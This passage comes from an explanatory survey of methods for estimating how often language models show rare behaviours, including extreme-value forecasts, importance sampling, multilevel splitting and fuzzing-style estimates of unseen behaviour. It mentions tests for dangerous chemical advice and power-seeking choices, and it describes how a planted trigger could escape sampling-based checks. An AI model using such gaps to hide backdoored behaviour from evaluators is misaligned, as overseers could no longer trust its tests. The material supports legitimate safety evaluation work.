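ψ = −ln(−ln p),

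and assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least ψ falls along a straight line. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples, predicts this pattern for many distributions.

If the line fits, −ln p for the best prompt shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

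| Number of prompts | −ln p for the best prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |

A tester who sampled one response to each of 1,000 prompts would probably not have seen this behavior. The forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that elicits it in about one of seven responses. To measure such low probabilities, Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed output strings, because a string's probability can be computed in one run of the model.

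The extreme-value method was tested on behaviors such as giving dangerous chemical information and choosing power-seeking actions. In forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, 86% of those about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

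A forecast can also help a tester decide how to search. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

The risk depends on more than the highest probability for any single request, because many low probabilities add up. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

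The method assumes that the sampled prompts and rarer ones follow the same pattern. A planted trigger without partial feedback would break this assumption. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 1,000 will probably not include it, and the trigger's effect can't be estimated from the probabilities for the sampled requests. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only for the same kind of prompts as those in the sample, but real users may change what they ask.

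### Importance sampling

Another approach is to sample mostly from prompts that are likely to produce the behavior, then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x in the distribution that the tester cares about and q(x) is its probability in the one that the tester samples from, then

P(behavior) = the average, over prompts x drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) · B(x),

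where B(x) is 1 if the model shows the behavior on x and 0 if not. Suppose the behavior occurs exactly when a prompt ends in "ocean", which one prompt in a million does. The tester draws 1,000 prompts from a distribution in which half end in "ocean" and gets about 500 hits. Each hit counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, the correct rate.

If prompts ending in "sea" cause the behavior just as often but the sampling distribution almost never includes them, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, and nothing in the 1,000 results would reveal the error.

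Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers. The behavior was outputting a particular token next under greedy decoding, and the prompts were random tokens from one of eight distributions, such as English words or Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

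They compared four methods:

- ITGIS uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats the positions as independent.
- MHIS walks from prompt to prompt using gradient-guided token replacement. A rule for accepting or rejecting each step makes it visit prompts in known proportions. It can find tokens that work only in combination.
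- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activation vectors on ordinary prompts and splits each into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. About 65,000 runs give over four billion artificial vectors, and QLD counts how many would produce the target token.
- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then reads off how often the gap would close.

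The two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, did best, followed by QLD. The bell-curve method did barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton note that a tester can use any method of searching for failures as an importance sampler if they can compute p(x)/q(x). This could work for the investigator models that Li and colleagues trained, since a language model assigns a probability q(x) to every prompt x it writes. The tester would also need a formula for p(x), which is easy to write for random tokens but not for prompts from real users.

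However, methods that only look for examples can't usefully estimate the probability of a behavior they don't find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that gives a chosen 256-bit hash, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. But treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A tester can therefore sometimes estimate how rare a behavior is without finding it, which is why Wu and Hilton want to improve methods like QLD even though it came third.

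### Multilevel splitting

Directed fuzzers keep the inputs that come closest to the target and change them further. Multilevel splitting does the same, but it also tracks how likely inputs at each distance are. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones:

P(score ≥ target) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ target | score ≥ Lₘ).

Suppose the behavior is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and the score is the response's length. The tester draws 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest responses. The shortest of those ten responses sets the first level, L₁. Small changes to the ten kept prompts then produce enough new ones to bring the total back to 100, and the tester accepts only prompts whose responses reach L₁. The longest ten of these set the second level, and so on:

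| Level | Response length | Share of 100 prompts that reach it | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 tokens | 10% | 0.1 |
| Second | 1,700 tokens | 10% | 0.01 |
| Third | 8,000 tokens | 10% | 0.001 |
| Target | 20,000 tokens | 30% | 0.0003 |

After three intermediate levels, 30 of the 100 prompts reach the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁴. If each new prompt takes one run, the estimate requires 100 + 3 × 90 = 370 responses. The same number of plain samples would have about an 11% chance of including at least one hit.

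The estimate is still rough. If all the samples at each level were independent, its standard error would be about 54% of the true value, and plain sampling would need around 11,000 responses to match that. The real error is larger, because prompts descended from the same ten prompts tend to be alike.

The method must sometimes reject changes that raise the score in order to keep the probabilities correct. If a change leads to a prompt that is one tenth as common in the chosen distribution as the current one, the standard rule accepts it only one time in ten. AFLGo has no such rule. It collects inputs near the target without preserving how common they are, so a tester can't calculate a probability from its seed pool.

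Splitting needs a score that gives partial credit, because under a yes-or-no score all 100 prompts would tie at zero and the method couldn't choose ten to keep. Splitting can also discard an important route to the behavior early. If the ten longest responses at the first level are all essays, the method may never return to the short, odd prompts that cause endless loops, in which case its estimate will be too low.

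### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces GA-AMLS, which applies splitting to the model's final activation vectors instead of to tokens. The method can change these vectors in small steps. The score is the gap between the target token's raw score and the highest score of any other token. When the gap reaches zero, the model would output the target. To keep the vectors realistic, the method fits a distribution to the activations of ordinary prompts and uses its gradient to guide each step.

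They used Wu and Hilton's test, with the same small models and target probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no prompt that produced the token, so their estimate was zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS came closest to the true values on average, though its errors varied more from token to token.

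Which method ranks first depends on how much an underestimate counts against it. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. QLD does better than GA-AMLS by this measure because QLD's errors are mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu also used a family of losses that let them adjust the balance between the penalties for low and high estimates. When the two penalties are about equal, GA-AMLS does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer QLD's high estimates, while a tester deciding where to focus limited effort may want the method with less bias.

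The choice of loss also helps explain why the importance samplers looked better in the earlier paper. An estimate of zero makes Wu and Hilton's loss infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This replaced the zeros with more sensible numbers, but someone testing a real model doesn't know the true probabilities and so can't fit the formula.

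Even the true values in this test are uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. A larger concern is that GA-AMLS may count vectors that no real prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, and they haven't tested the method on longer responses or on models of modern size.

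### What RareTrap's probabilities mean

RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues used to find runaway and repetitive output, is also a form of multilevel splitting, and its main purpose is to estimate probabilities. It needs a distribution of prompts it can sample from exactly, so it constructs one. For each 40-token prompt, it draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a helper model's embeddings to convert them into tokens.

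The method starts with 200 such prompts. If at least 20 show the behavior, it reports their share and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 prompts and proceeds by levels, keeping 10% at each level. The figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" therefore comes from cases where the behavior was so common that splitting wasn't needed. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on ten open-weight models. The other 24 tests took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

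The run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort went much like the example above. The levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have received no text.

These figures aren't estimates of how often users would see runaway output. The prompts are strings of tokens that hardly anyone would type, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. The results also change greatly with the helper model. This table shows the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens for five of the open-weight models:

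| Tested model | Prompts built from its own embeddings | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron, changing the helper changes the estimate by a factor of almost 60. Each estimate is the probability for a different set of prompts, so neither is wrong. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as rates in deployment. The last column is useful for comparing models, since they all received prompts from the same distribution. But the ranking may not hold for ordinary requests, because Mistral looks safer than GPT-OSS when each model supplies its own embeddings and more dangerous when both get prompts built from Qwen's embeddings.

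Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four tests, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these tests covered. Ties could cause errors at any probability, because many responses can have the same length and the method doesn't correct for this.

### The chance of finding something new

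All of these methods need a behavior that someone has already defined. Software testers have a way to estimate the chance that the next input will do something no earlier input has done. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows it from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. In fuzzing, each path through the program is a species and each input is an animal that the researcher catches. The Good–Turing estimate is

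chance that the next input finds a new path ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. To see why, imagine setting aside one of the n inputs at random. The chance that no other input took its path is f₁/n, and this is roughly the chance that one more input would find something new.

In a test of the image library libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and found 447 paths that only one input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 447/63,600,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so finding the next new path should take about 142,000 more inputs, or a minute and a half. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 8 × 10⁻⁷. If every undiscovered bug lies on a new path, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

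A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could find in total. It uses f₂, the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken:

total ≈ paths found + f₁²/(2f₂).

After 12 hours, the estimate was 4,944 + 447²/(2 × 70), or about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, it was only about 5,200, which was too low, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. Both estimates also cover only what AFL can reach from its starting inputs, not everything the program can do.

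These estimates assume that every input comes from the same distribution, which is not true of guided fuzzing. A greybox fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and find that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relies on them might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

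The estimate can also be too high when the tester counts pieces of code instead of whole paths. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a new area of a program and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimated "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

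Testers do not know how far they can trust estimates of a large program's total coverage, because nobody knows the true total. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to check 12 estimators on artificial programs generated with known totals.

A tester could use the same idea for language models by sorting responses into kinds. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 randomly chosen requests, and 40 sequences of tool calls appear exactly once. The chance that the next request produces a new sequence is about 0.4%. For any one sequence that the tester named in advance and never saw, the 3/n bound is 0.03%. The chance of some new sequence is higher because there may be many unseen sequences, each very rare. A model that passes the test for every behavior on a list can therefore still surprise its users fairly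 often.

The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts results into kinds. If every new set of activations counted as a new kind, nearly every kind would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to 100% however well the model behaved. The tester should also use randomly drawn requests, as in OpenAI's simulation, because a guided search chooses prompts based on earlier results, which biases the estimate (adaptive bias).
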